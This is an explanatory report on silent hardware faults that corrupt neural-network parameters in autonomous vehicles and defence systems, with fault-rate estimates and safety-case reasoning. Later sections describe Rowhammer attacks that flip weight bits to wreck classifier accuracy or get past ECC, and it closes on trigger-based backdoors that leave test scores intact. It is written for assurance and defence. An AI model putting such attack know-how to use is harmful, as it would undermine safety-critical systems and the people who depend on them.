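# Silent hardware failures in AI systems for autonomous vehicles and defence: undetected accuracy loss and how to assure against it

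## How a hardware fault can silently change an AI system

A silent hardware failure occurs when computing equipment stores or produces a wrong value and no check reports it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Training sets those numbers, and a car, aircraft or weapon then normally uses them unchanged. If a fault changes one of them in memory, the computer keeps running the same program at the same speed, but the network may become less accurate on every input, on a few inputs, or on none.

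Meta (2025) defines silent data corruptions as undetected data errors caused by hardware, and considers them particularly harmful to AI systems, which need accurate data both in training and in use. Meta is writing about data centres, where engineers can take a suspect machine out of service and examine it, but a vehicle has to act on its computer's outputs within a fraction of a second.

### From the camera to the brakes

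The driving computer that Tesla introduced in 2019 is a convenient example of an embedded computer (one built into a larger machine) because the company published much of its layout. In slides for that year's Hot Chips conference, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues listed its inputs, including cameras, radar, satellite positioning, maps and steering angle. The computer sends its results to the controllers of the actuators, the devices that steer, brake and accelerate.

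An image signal processor turns raw camera readings into a usable picture, which then goes into memory. One of the chip's two neural-network accelerators, circuits that do little besides multiply and add, reads the picture from there. Tesla's accelerator has a grid of 96 by 96 multipliers, each of which multiplies an 8-bit piece of image data by an 8-bit weight and adds the product to a running total. After some scaling, the totals from one layer of the network become the inputs to the next. Engineers call these temporary values activations. The last layer's outputs describe the scene, including, for instance, the position of a lane edge or a pedestrian. Planning software uses them to choose a path and a speed, and the actuator controllers carry out the choice.

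The parameters take a different route. At start-up, the computer copies them from a file in permanent storage, such as flash memory, into main memory. This is usually DRAM, a dense memory that holds each bit as a small electric charge. The parameters then move to faster memory on the accelerator, and from there into small buffers beside the multipliers. According to WikiChip's *Inside Tesla’s Neural Processor In The FSD Chip*, each accelerator has 32 mebibytes of on-chip memory and can read up to 256 bytes of image data and 128 bytes of weights from it in every clock cycle. Tesla's second-generation chip reads the same amounts per cycle, according to SemiAnalysis, but has three accelerators. Li, Hari and colleagues, in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, describe much the same sequence as the general pattern, from DRAM to a shared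 on-chip buffer and then to a separate buffer for weights in each processing unit.

Several copies of one parameter can therefore exist at once, and a fault may affect only one of them. Makers of military systems publish little about how their hardware moves parameters, so we infer from how accelerators generally work that a drone or a missile moves them along a similar route.

### Fault, error and failure

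Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which people treat as synonyms in everyday speech. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

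Suppose a high-energy particle strikes a memory chip and flips one bit of a neural network's weight from 0 to 1. The strike is the fault, and the wrong weight is the error. If the network then misses a cyclist, the perception system has failed. The car may still behave correctly, because its radar may detect the cyclist. A fault can also be an ageing circuit or a deliberate attack such as Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory.

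Many errors never become failures. Avižienis and colleagues explain that the system may never need the part of its state that contains the error, or may overwrite that part before using it. For example, a wrong weight in a network that a car runs only for parking has no effect on a motorway.

Terminology varies between fields. Papers on neural networks often apply "fault" to the flipped bit itself. *AFarePart* (2025), a study of how to divide a network among accelerators, uses "weight faults" for bit flips in stored parameters and "activation faults" for flips in inputs and temporary values. In the older usage of Avižienis and colleagues, a "silent failure" is one in which the system delivers no output at all, which is close to the opposite of what an AI engineer would expect. They call a system "fail-silent" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, of that kind. A network with a corrupted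 weight keeps delivering outputs, some of them wrong, with no warning. They call this an "unsignalled failure".

A flipped bit can end in four ways:

- It has no effect. Nothing reads the bit, something overwrites it, or the change is too small to alter a result.
- The hardware corrects it, and the program receives the right value.
- The hardware detects it but cannot repair it. The computer reports an uncorrectable error, and the system can restart, switch to a backup or stop.
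- Nothing reports it, and the wrong value changes a result. This is silent data corruption.

An empty error log is weak evidence that the parameters are intact, because the log is empty both when a bit flip has no effect and when it silently corrupts a result. A flip in program code or in a memory address can cause a crash that somebody will notice. A flip in a weight seldom causes a crash, because the accelerator can multiply by any bit pattern.

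Experimenters also define "silent data corruption" more narrowly than Meta, whose definition covers any undetected data error. In their main results, Li and colleagues counted one only when the network's top-ranked class differed from that in a fault-free run. A bit flip that changed intermediate values but not the top class did not count. An assessor therefore cannot directly compare rates from the two kinds of source.

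### Why a momentary fault can last

Engineers call many of these events "transient" or "soft" because they leave the hardware undamaged. But the wrong value stays until something overwrites it with a correct one.

A bit flip in an activation lasts only a moment, because the accelerator computes new activations for every frame. Software that combines several frames can often smooth over the one odd result. A flip in a weight can last much longer, because normal operation reads the model's parameters without rewriting them. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames in an hour, and a weight that flips in main memory at the start of that hour can affect all of them. Combining frames helps less in this case, since the same wrong weight is used for each one. A convolutional network, a common type for images, also applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture,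 so one bad weight enters the calculation at every position, while one bad activation starts in a single place.

*FATCAT* (2026), a security study, reports that on real hardware a fault in the weights persisted across runs because the software copied them into graphics memory only once, at loading. A fault during one run of the network did not affect later runs.

How long a wrong parameter lasts depends on which copy the fault has corrupted. In a buffer beside the multipliers, it lasts until the accelerator refills the buffer, often within the same frame. In the accelerator's larger on-chip memory, it lasts until it is overwritten from main memory, which may happen every frame if the network is too big to fit on the chip, and perhaps only at a restart if it fits. In main memory, it lasts until the computer reloads the model from storage. If the stored file is wrong, reloading restores the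 wrong value.

Protections also differ by where the fault occurs. *NAPER* (2025) proposes a scheme to protect parameters in caches and main memory, and leaves bit flips in logic circuits and temporary results to other methods.

### How much one bit can change

Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, the binary counterpart of scientific notation. It has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. The sign bit marks the number as positive or negative, the exponent sets its scale as a power of two, and the mantissa holds its digits. If *s*, *e* and *m* are the three fields read as whole numbers, then for all but a few special patterns

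value = (−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024).

Take a weight of 0.05. The nearest number that the format can hold is 0.049988, with *e* = 10 (01010 in binary) and *m* = 614. If the top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, *e* becomes 26. The weight grows by a factor of 2^16, or 65,536, to 3,276. (Without the initial rounding it would be about 3,277.)

Accelerators in vehicles often use 8-bit integers instead, as Tesla's does. The developer picks a scale, say 0.01, and stores a weight of 0.05 as the integer 5, or 00000101. In two's complement, the usual encoding for signed integers, the leading bit counts for −128. Flipping that bit changes the integer to 5 − 128 = −123 and the weight to −1.23, while flipping the lowest bit changes them to 4 and 0.04.

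| Format | Bit that flips | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | sign | 0.049988 | −0.049988 |
| 16-bit floating point | top exponent bit | 0.049988 | 3,276 |
| 16-bit floating point | second exponent bit | 0.049988 | 0.000195 |
| 16-bit floating point | lowest mantissa bit | 0.049988 | 0.050018 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | sign | 0.05 | −1.23 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | next-highest bit | 0.05 | 0.69 |
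| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | lowest bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A sign-bit flip is fairly mild in the floating-point weight but is the worst single flip in the integer. Li and colleagues flipped single bits in a simulated accelerator running image classifiers, with each fault lasting for one run of the network. Flips in the high exponent bits of floating-point numbers tended to change the classifier's answer, while flips in the sign and mantissa did not. Flips from 0 to 1 in those exponent bits also did more harm than flips from 1 to 0. This follows from the formula, because every number smaller than 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so a flip there can only enlarge it, and trained weights are usually much smaller than 2. *RobustNCL* (2026), which examined weights held in DRAM, also describes flips in high exponent bits greatly increasing a weight's value, and adds that a sign flip can alter a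 network's behaviour by reversing a weight's polarity.

Faults can do more damage in number formats that can represent very large values, though how much more depends on the network. For a classifier called NiN, Li and colleagues put the probability that a fault reached the output at 1.62% with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 0.28% with 16-bit ones. For AlexNet, another classifier, the figures were 0.38% and 0.32%.

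Storing weights as integers limits the damage a single bit flip can do. *SANAI* (2026) explains that a flip in bit *j* changes the stored integer by 2^*j*, and that a sign flip moves the weight by half its range. At a scale of 0.01, no flip can push a weight outside −1.28 to 1.27. This limit also makes the flip harder to detect. A weight of 3,276 among neighbours below 1 would fail a simple range check, but an uncorrupted weight could have a value of −1.23.

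### What error-correcting memory repairs

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with each word of data so that the memory controller can repair or report some bit flips. The usual form, single-error correction and double-error detection (SECDED), typically adds 8 check bits to 64 bits of data, which can hold four 16-bit weights or eight 8-bit ones.

A small version with four data bits shows how this works. The word has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and the other four hold check bits. When the controller writes the word, it sets the check bit in position 1 so that positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 together contain an even number of ones. Bit 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, bit 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7, and bit 0 for all eight. When the controller reads the word, it counts the ones in each of these four groups again.

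Let the data be 1011.

- One flip, at position 6: checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 gives the position. The count over all eight is odd, as it should be after one flip. The controller inverts bit 6 and delivers the right data.
- Two flips, at positions 3 and 6: checks 1 and 4 fail, which would point to position 5, but the count over all eight is even. That combination means two flips, so the controller repairs nothing and reports an uncorrectable error.
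- Three flips, at positions 3, 6 and 7: the count over all eight is odd again and only check 2 fails. The controller "repairs" bit 2, and every check then passes. The program receives 0000, and the log, if there is one, records a corrected error.

In a full 72-bit word, the controller catches some triple flips but miscorrects others. The eight checks can produce 128 patterns that indicate an odd number of flips, and 72 of these match a single-bit position. If three flips produce one of the 72, the controller inverts a fourth, healthy bit and passes the damaged word on. If they produce one of the other 56, it reports an uncorrectable error.

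ECC also protects data only while it is in the memory that ECC covers. If a defective circuit computes a wrong value and stores it, the controller generates check bits that match the wrong value, so ECC detects no error. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of defective graphics processors that includes a deployment at the technology company ByteDance, found that standard ECC did not catch bit flips arising in the processors' logic. Those machines were training language models in a data centre, but the same limit applies to a vehicle's chip, because there too the controller generates the check bits after the value has been computed. Knowing that a computer "has ECC" is therefore of little use unless the designer also states which copies of the parameters it covers and what protects the rest.

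### Assurance, certification and the safety case

Assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". In their account, achieving it requires both designing a system to prevent or tolerate faults and reaching confidence in the result, by removing faults and forecasting how many remain and what they are likely to do.

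Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or a body it recognises, that a product or process meets stated requirements, which usually come from standards. The central standard for faults in road vehicle electronics is ISO 26262, which grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. According to Li and colleagues, ASIL D requires the whole chip that runs the network to have a failure rate from soft errors below 10 FIT. One FIT ("failures in time") is one failure in a billion hours of operation, so 10 FIT is one failure in 100 million hours.

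A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a claim about the whole machine into smaller claims until each is supported by a test, an analysis or a service record. For corrupted parameters, the smaller claims might be that bits flip no more often than a given rate, that ECC corrects or reports a given share of the flips, that only a measured fraction of the rest changes the network's output enough to matter, and that the vehicle reaches a safe state in time whenever a check reports an error. An assessor has to examine each claim separately. A low flip rate does not establish the others, and neither does high accuracy on a test set, since developers ordinarily measure it with the parameters intact.

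## Accidental causes and how often they occur

To support a claim that bits flip no more often than a given rate, an engineer needs a list of the things that can flip them. For each cause, the engineer needs to know how often it occurs, whether it affects memory or arithmetic, and whether the fault is transient, intermittent or permanent. Transient faults were described earlier. Intermittent faults come and go, often with temperature or workload, and permanent faults remain until somebody replaces the part.

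Researchers classify defects differently. In *ITHICA*, a study from Stanford and Google, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) class every manufacturing defect as a permanent fault, because the flaw stays in the chip even when its errors come and go. In *Veritas*, Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) attribute both intermittent and permanent faults to silicon defects. The table below also separates intermittent from permanent faults, because a test can easily miss an error that comes and goes.

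| Cause | Duration | Mostly affects | Form of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from cosmic rays | Transient | Memory | Flips per megabit per hour |
| Alpha particles from the chip's own materials | Transient | Memory | Flips per megabit per hour |
| Manufacturing defect that factory tests miss | Intermittent or permanent | Arithmetic, sometimes caches | Defective chips per million, and errors per hour on each |
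| Ageing | Intermittent, later permanent | Both | Rises with years of use |
| Heat | Intermittent | Both | Multiplies other rates |
| Low voltage | Intermittent | Both | Multiplies other rates |
| Failing memory chip | Intermittent or permanent | Memory | Failing chips per million |

Heat and low voltage mostly expose weaknesses a chip already has, so an engineer who gives them separate rates will count some errors twice. Vavelidou and colleagues also list design bugs, which affect most or all chips in a batch. A backup computer built from the same chip will probably have the same bug.

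The rates in the last column cannot simply be added, because the errors are spread differently across chips. Neutrons strike every chip, so two healthy chips of the same type in the same place will have about the same number of bit flips. A manufacturing defect affects very few chips, but it affects those repeatedly.

### Neutrons and alpha particles

Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere and set off showers of particles, including neutrons, some of which reach the ground. When a particle passes through a chip, it can release electric charge, and if enough charge collects at one transistor, the stored bit flips. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) lists three sources of soft errors at ground level: high-energy neutrons that hit silicon, low-energy neutrons that react with boron-10 in the chip,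 and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip.

Arithmetic circuits are less susceptible to these strikes than on-chip memory, according to Chatzopoulos and colleagues. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which some drones and aircraft use, also store their own circuit layout in memory, so a bit flip there can change the circuit itself until the system reloads the layout.

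To measure a chip's sensitivity, a laboratory runs it in a neutron beam far stronger than the natural flux (the number of neutrons that cross a square centimetre in an hour). If *N* bits flip in a memory of *B* bits after *F* neutrons have crossed each square centimetre, then

cross-section per bit = *N* / (*F* × *B*)

and the expected flip rate per bit in service is the cross-section times the local flux. Later sections take up how well deliberately injected faults match such tests. Chip makers seldom publish the results. Dimitris Gizopoulos of the University of Athens, writing in the blog Computer Architecture Today, calls failure rates valuable trade secrets. An engineer who wants the figure for a particular embedded GPU or automotive processor will usually have to ask the supplier for it.

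### From a rate per megabit to a fleet of 100,000 cars

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an earlier finding that ground-level neutrons have a 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ probability of flipping a given bit of SRAM, the fast memory used on chips, in one nanosecond. That is about 4.8 × 10⁻¹² per bit per hour, or 4,800 FIT (flips per billion hours) per megabit.

The example needs five assumptions:

- **Sensitivity:** 4,800 FIT per megabit. The figure is second-hand and does not come from a test of an automotive chip.
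- **Memory:** 25 million parameters of 8 bits each, all in on-chip SRAM, which makes 200 megabits. The network is invented, but it would fit in the 32 mebibytes of one of Tesla's 2019 accelerators.
- **Use:** each car runs for one hour a day and reloads its parameters at every start.
- **Place:** sea level, at a middle latitude.
- **ECC:** it cuts the error rate by a factor of 1,000. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper from Meta, cites this factor for SRAM from earlier work on radiation.

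The rate for one car is 4,800 × 200 = 960,000 FIT, or 0.00096 flips an hour. A car driven 365 hours a year would have an average of 0.35 flips a year. A fleet of 100,000 such cars drives 100,000 hours a day and would have an average of 96 flips a day.

In the same paper, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also quote a figure that implies a much lower rate. They give a 10% chance of at least one flip a month in a typical network of more than 10 million parameters, which corresponds to an average of 0.105 flips a month. If the network has exactly 10 million parameters of 32 bits each (they do not give the number of bits), it occupies 320 megabits, and the rate is about 450 FIT per megabit, taking a month as 730 hours.

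| | At 4,800 FIT per megabit | At 450 FIT per megabit |
|---|---|---|
| Per vehicle-year, no ECC | 0.35 | 0.033 |
| Per day in 100,000 cars, no ECC | 96 | 9 |
| Per vehicle-year, with ECC | 0.00035 | 0.000033 |
| Per day in 100,000 cars, with ECC | 0.096 (one in 10 days) | 0.009 (one in 111 days) |

None of these results should go into a safety case until a beam test of the actual chip has replaced the first assumption, because two figures quoted in a single paper differ tenfold. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* also cites an estimate of 50,000 FIT for SRAM without ECC, but gives no memory size, so the estimate cannot be used as a rate per megabit.

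The ECC factor needs the same scrutiny. With SECDED, an error can remain only if at least two bits flip in the same word. Two separate neutrons will almost never cause this. At the higher rate, with parameters reloaded every hour, it would happen less than once in 100,000 years across the whole fleet. Nearly all the remaining errors must therefore come from single particles that flip several neighbouring cells. Chip designers reduce these errors by placing the bits of each word far apart, and the supplier's beam data should show how well that has worked. SECDED also detects the double flips among the remaining errors, so those are not silent.

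All these figures include harmless bit flips as well as harmful ones. They exclude main memory, for which the engineer has to repeat the calculation using a rate measured on DRAM.

### Altitude and latitude

Air absorbs neutrons, so the flux rises quickly with height. A common approximation multiplies the sea-level flux by

e^((1033 − *d*)/131)

where *d* is the mass of air overhead in grams per square centimetre, about 1,033 at sea level. At the height of Denver, roughly 1,600 metres, *d* is about 851 and the flux is four times as high. The last column below applies these factors to the 200 megabits of the example, at 4,800 FIT per megabit and without ECC.

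| Platform | Height | Neutron flux (sea level = 1) | Hours per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Sea level | 1 | 1,040 |
| Car | 1,600 m | 4 | 260 |
| Small drone | 120 m | 1.1 | 930 |
| Surveillance drone | 6,000 m | about 70 | 15 |
| Fast jet | 12,000 m | about 500 | 2 |

The formula gives a factor of nearly 600 for the jet, but this is an overestimate because the increase in neutron flux with altitude is starting to level off at that height. A jet also spends part of each flight lower down. The factors apply only to neutrons, since alpha particles from the chip's own materials are as common at sea level as at 12,000 metres. For military aircraft, the increase in flux is well established, but the sensitivity of their chips is inferred from that of commercial ones.

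Latitude has a smaller effect. The Earth's magnetic field deflects some cosmic rays, most strongly near the equator, where the sea-level flux is roughly half that at high latitudes. At jet altitudes the difference is several-fold. A solar eruption can also increase the flux for some hours. Airbus named intense solar radiation as a possible cause of corrupted flight-control data in an A320 in 2025.

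Outside the atmosphere, the main radiation hazards to a satellite are protons and heavier ions, so its risk cannot be estimated by scaling the sea-level neutron rate. The number of these particles that reach a chip depends on the orbit, the shielding and the Sun. A single heavy ion can also damage a chip permanently. A neutron-beam test done for a car is therefore a poor guide to how the same chip would behave in orbit.

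### Defects that pass the factory tests

Factory tests catch 95% to 99% of defective chips, according to University of Athens researchers cited in a 2026 Infobae report, which drew on the news agency Europa Press. If 5% of chips left the production line defective and the tests caught 99% of those, about 500 defective chips would still pass for every million chips made. To bring this down to one in a million, the tests could miss only one defective chip in 50,000.

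Data-centre operators learned how many hardware faults escape detection because they run very large numbers of identical machines. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor whose wrong results led to missing rows in a database. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recounts a similar fault at Meta, in which a machine occasionally computed a file's size as zero.

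The phrase "one in a thousand" covers a wide range of findings:

| Operator | Processors that can silently compute wrongly | Range between chip types |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 1,000 per million | 318 to 1,857 |
| Meta | About 1,000 per million | Not given |
| Alibaba | 361 per million | 8 to 929 |

The Google row covers 11 computing platforms and comes from Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. They regard the platform figures as lower bounds, because their tests cannot find every bad chip. They also estimate that 5,000 chips per million have some manufacturing defect that factory tests missed, against an industry target of 100 to 500. Chatzopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, report the Meta figure. Alibaba's figure is the most exact. Wang and colleagues tested over a million processors for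 32 months, and the manufacturer confirmed every faulty processor they reported. Neither Google nor Alibaba found that newer chips were clearly better.

Operators report finding defects at different stages. Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors before they went into service. At Google, a few days of testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines on one large platform. This is partly because they counted different things. Google included machines identified through crashes and other suspicious events, while Alibaba relied mainly on a fixed set of 633 tests, which would tend to find most of the defects they can detect in the first few runs. Meta (2022) reported that tests run alongside normal work could find, within 15 days, 70% of the corruptions that its less frequent tests might take six months to find. Only the less frequent tests could find the other 30%.

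### How often a defective chip goes wrong

Gizopoulos points out in Computer Architecture Today that "one in a thousand" is the proportion of chips that are defective, not how often they produce wrong results. Gizopoulos adds that nobody knows the rate of incidents, which depends on how often a program uses the defective circuit while the defect is active.

Google has published partial data on how often these errors occur. Mitra and colleagues tested processors already known to be defective and found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one in about 1,200 hours. For defective machine-learning accelerators, which they checked during real training work, the median was 916,000 per billion hours. Wang and colleagues measured rates from one error in 100 minutes to hundreds a minute, depending on the processor and the test.

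*Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta recorded six silent corruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 language model on about 16,000 graphics processors. That is roughly 290 per billion processor-hours, averaged across good and bad chips. Google's figures give the same order of magnitude, since one chip in a thousand with 820,000 errors per billion hours averages out at 820 across all chips. The agreement is only rough, because Google's figure is a median and Meta could count only the corruptions that somebody noticed.

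Most of the known silent errors arise in arithmetic. Chatzopoulos and colleagues rate floating-point units and vector units, which process many numbers at once, as the most likely sources. They note that these units usually have little or no protection, whereas caches commonly have parity or SECDED. Of the 27 faulty processors that Wang and colleagues examined closely, 19 made computation errors and the other eight failed to keep data consistent between parts of the chip. Wang and colleagues caution that defects elsewhere may be just as common but cause crashes, which people notice.

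Defects also flip bits in a different pattern from particles. Wang and colleagues found that a given processor running a given test tended to flip the same bit positions each time, and sometimes flipped more than one bit at once. In floating-point numbers the flips were mostly in the fraction (the mantissa), so about 80% of the errors in 32-bit values changed the result by less than 5%. Errors in integers were larger, and 40% of those in 32-bit integers changed the value by more than 100%. This part of the study did not cover the 8-bit integers common in vehicle accelerators.

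### Heat, voltage and age

Wang and colleagues found that six of the 27 processors made errors exponentially more often as they warmed, even within their permitted temperature range. One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, and several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. On another, a defective core made errors only when neighbouring cores were busy, because they shared its cooling and heated it.

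Temperature only partly explains when errors occur. Vavelidou and colleagues tested over 3,000 defective or suspect servers and detected errors on 100. The best predictor of an error was the sequence of instructions leading up to the vulnerable one. The same instruction, given the same inputs, could return a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Only one of the servers they analysed produced errors in single-instruction tests, so a short self-test when a car starts would probably miss most defects of this kind.

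Lowering the voltage saves power, but it slows transistors and reduces the charge needed to flip a bit. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues link low-voltage operation to failed writes and disturbed reads in SRAM. Field evidence is limited. Gizopoulos mentions reports that silent errors become more frequent when chips age and run at low voltage, but only as an example of how little detail the industry gives.

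Ageing also slows transistors, so designers allow for it with margins of voltage and speed. A chip that has used up its margin may at first fail only on its slowest paths when hot, and later under ordinary conditions. Data centres provide little evidence about this stage. Mitra and colleagues found chips that passed their tests and then degraded in service, but they usually saw these failures well before the end of the chip's expected life and do not attribute them to wear. A car may still be in use after 15 years, long after most operators would have replaced a server.

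### Failing memory chips

A memory chip can develop cells that lose their charge too quickly or always return the same value. If a bad cell stores part of a weight, reloading the model does not help for long, because the correct value goes back into the same cell.

Such chips can go unnoticed for a long time in ordinary computers. Gabriele Svelto, an engineer at Mozilla, added a short memory test that runs after the Firefox browser crashes. Tom's Hardware's *Memory bit flips cause up to 15% of Firefox crashes* reports this estimate by Svelto and his finding that about half of the bit-flip crashes came from genuine hardware faults. According to Cnews.cz's *Prohlížeč Firefox začal kontrolovat, jestli počítač nemá vadnou paměť. Výsledky vývojáře šokovaly*, the test directly flagged unstable memory in only about 25,000 of 470,000 crash reports, or 5%. Svelto believes this is too low because the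 test checks at most one gibibyte for no more than three seconds.

These numbers cannot be used to derive a failure rate for vehicles. They measure the share of crashes rather than the share of computers affected, and a computer with faulty memory sends more crash reports than one with working memory. Most home computers also lack ECC, which would have corrected many of the bit flips and could have logged them.

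### What carries over to a vehicle's chips

Gizopoulos argues that silicon defects affect small embedded devices as much as data centres, which is consistent with the physics. The data-centre rates are harder to apply to automotive chips. According to another post on Computer Architecture Today, manufacturers aim for 100 defective parts per million in commercial chips and close to none in automotive ones, which suppliers test more severely. But Google's experience shows that the actual defect rate can exceed the target by a factor of ten or more without the manufacturer knowing, and carmakers do not usually publish the counts needed to check whether automotive chips meet their target.

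Vehicles are worse off than data centres because their computers face larger temperature changes. Alibaba keeps the temperature in its data centres nearly constant, while a car's computer may start at −20°C and later run in a cabin that has stood in the sun. However, Mitra and colleagues note that safety-critical systems often duplicate circuits and compare the results, which commodity chips seldom do because of the cost. This protects a vehicle's neural network only if the accelerator's circuits are duplicated too. A drone built around a commercial computing module has the commercial defect rate, whatever standard the rest of the aircraft meets.

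In the fleet of 100,000 cars, the data-centre rates of 361 to 1,000 per million would mean that between 36 and 100 cars have a chip that can silently compute wrongly. If each of these chips erred at Google's median rate, it would produce a wrong result about once every three years in a car driven for an hour a day, and the fleet would have between 11 and 30 wrong results a year. The memory flips that remain after ECC come to about 3 to 35 a year across the fleet, depending on the radiation rate, so defective chips could be as large a source of error as radiation. But if automotive suppliers really let through only one such chip in a million, there is only about a 10% chance that the fleet contains any.

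## Deliberate corruption of model parameters

The rates in the previous section describe faults that nobody chose. For such faults, an engineer can estimate

harmful flips per hour = flips per hour × share of flips that do harm

using averages for both terms. An attacker can raise the first term by many orders of magnitude and push the second towards 1. A random flip in a 16-bit floating-point weight has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit, where it usually does the most damage, but an attacker can keep trying until a flip lands there.

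Deliberate attacks also undermine the assumption that faults are independent. A neutron will almost never corrupt the same weight in a main computer and its backup, but a tampered model file affects both. The likelihood of an attack can't be expressed as a FIT rate, so this part of the safety case has to rest on an argument about who could change the parameters, what they would need, and what would stop them. Any claim about the rate of accidental flips holds only if that argument does.

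### One flip on a workstation card

Researchers have known for over a decade that Rowhammer can flip bits in ordinary computer memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show this on a graphics card with its own memory. The researchers used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 DRAM, and left ECC off. They tested each of four memory banks (the blocks into which a DRAM chip divides its rows) for about 30 hours and found eight flips in total, each in a different row.

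They then used four of these flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The attacker was an ordinary user whose program shared the card with the victim's. In the best-known result, reported on the project's website, GPUHammer, one flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The classifier had 1,000 classes, so random guessing would also have scored 0.1%.

That figure is the worst of 50 attempts, each flipping a bit in a different weight. Two of the four flips caused a similar collapse in all five classifiers, while the other two changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In networks with 32-bit weights, none of the available flips fell on the most damaging bit, and the harm was limited. With one of the damaging flips, however, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the classifiers' accuracy on average, and all 50 took about half an hour per model.

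Lin and colleagues did not test the 8-bit integers common in vehicle accelerators. A single bit flip is less likely to cause a collapse with these integers because their range is fixed. An attacker who can flip more bits would be less constrained by this.

In July 2025, NVIDIA advised turning on ECC, which would have corrected all eight flips. ECC uses about 6% of this card's memory and can slow a network by up to 10%, so some operators leave it off. An assessor should therefore check the ECC setting on the installed computer rather than rely on the data sheet.

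### Flips that ECC cannot repair

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applied a more intense form of the attack to four NVIDIA workstation cards. It produced 57,247 flips in four banks of an A6000, compared with 22 when the 2025 method was repeated on the same card. When flips are that dense, two or three sometimes fall in the same protected word, which is more than SECDED can repair.

With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards, within blocks of the size that ECC protects. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. With ECC on, only the triple flips could have caused silent corruption. The researchers could turn ECC on only in the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against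 Rowhammer* wrongly presents the counts from all four cards as results with ECC on.

With ECC on, the A6000 produced 94 detected uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption, which followed the pattern of the earlier three-flip example. One case on one card is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that ECC can fail silently under attack.

The detected errors occurred about once an hour. In the earlier fleet example, separate neutrons would cause such an error less than once in 100,000 years. That example used on-chip memory and the experiment used DRAM, but no plausible difference between the two types of memory would explain such different error rates.

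Detected errors can also do harm. On these cards, one uncorrectable error stops every running program until somebody resets the card, so an attacker who cannot corrupt a network silently may still be able to shut it down. The card also took up to 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting an error, about a third of the time between frames for a camera running at 30 frames a second, and programs could use the corrupted data during that delay.

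Lin and colleagues used these errors to corrupt the tables that a graphics card uses to locate data, and from there took control of the host computer. They did not use the errors to damage a neural network, but an attacker with this control can overwrite any weight directly, and ECC will treat the new value as correct.

NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium that passed the guidance on to its members, lists the main measures:

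- turn on ECC
- use the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach (the IOMMU)
- monitor memory errors and unexpected resets
- review who shares a card.

OSG adds that neither ECC alone nor a driver update fully solves the problem. Lin and colleagues also found a gap in monitoring, as the cards' count of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stopped rising.

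Several other cards showed no flips at all:

| Memory | Cards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards, laptop RTX 3080 | None |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None |
| HBM2 | A30 | None |
| HBM2e | A100, with the 2025 method | None |

According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also says that the newer method produced no flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e. Memory type alone does not determine the result, since the table includes GDDR6 cards both with and without flips. Lin and colleagues suggest that the unaffected cards may have different built-in defences, which a more sophisticated attack might overcome, or may not be vulnerable at all. A change of method alone raised the A6000's count from 22 flips to 57,247, so a safety case should date any "no flips found" result, and somebody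 should review that result when a stronger attack appears.

### Corruption that leaves test scores intact

A classifier that drops to 0.1% accuracy would fail any test. In a vehicle, its sudden wrong outputs might also conflict with the radar or with the previous second of video. An attacker who wants the fault to stay hidden needs the network to work normally until its input contains a chosen pattern, called a trigger, and then to give the answer the attacker wants. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Rerunning the usual test set will not reveal it, because the test images do not contain the trigger.

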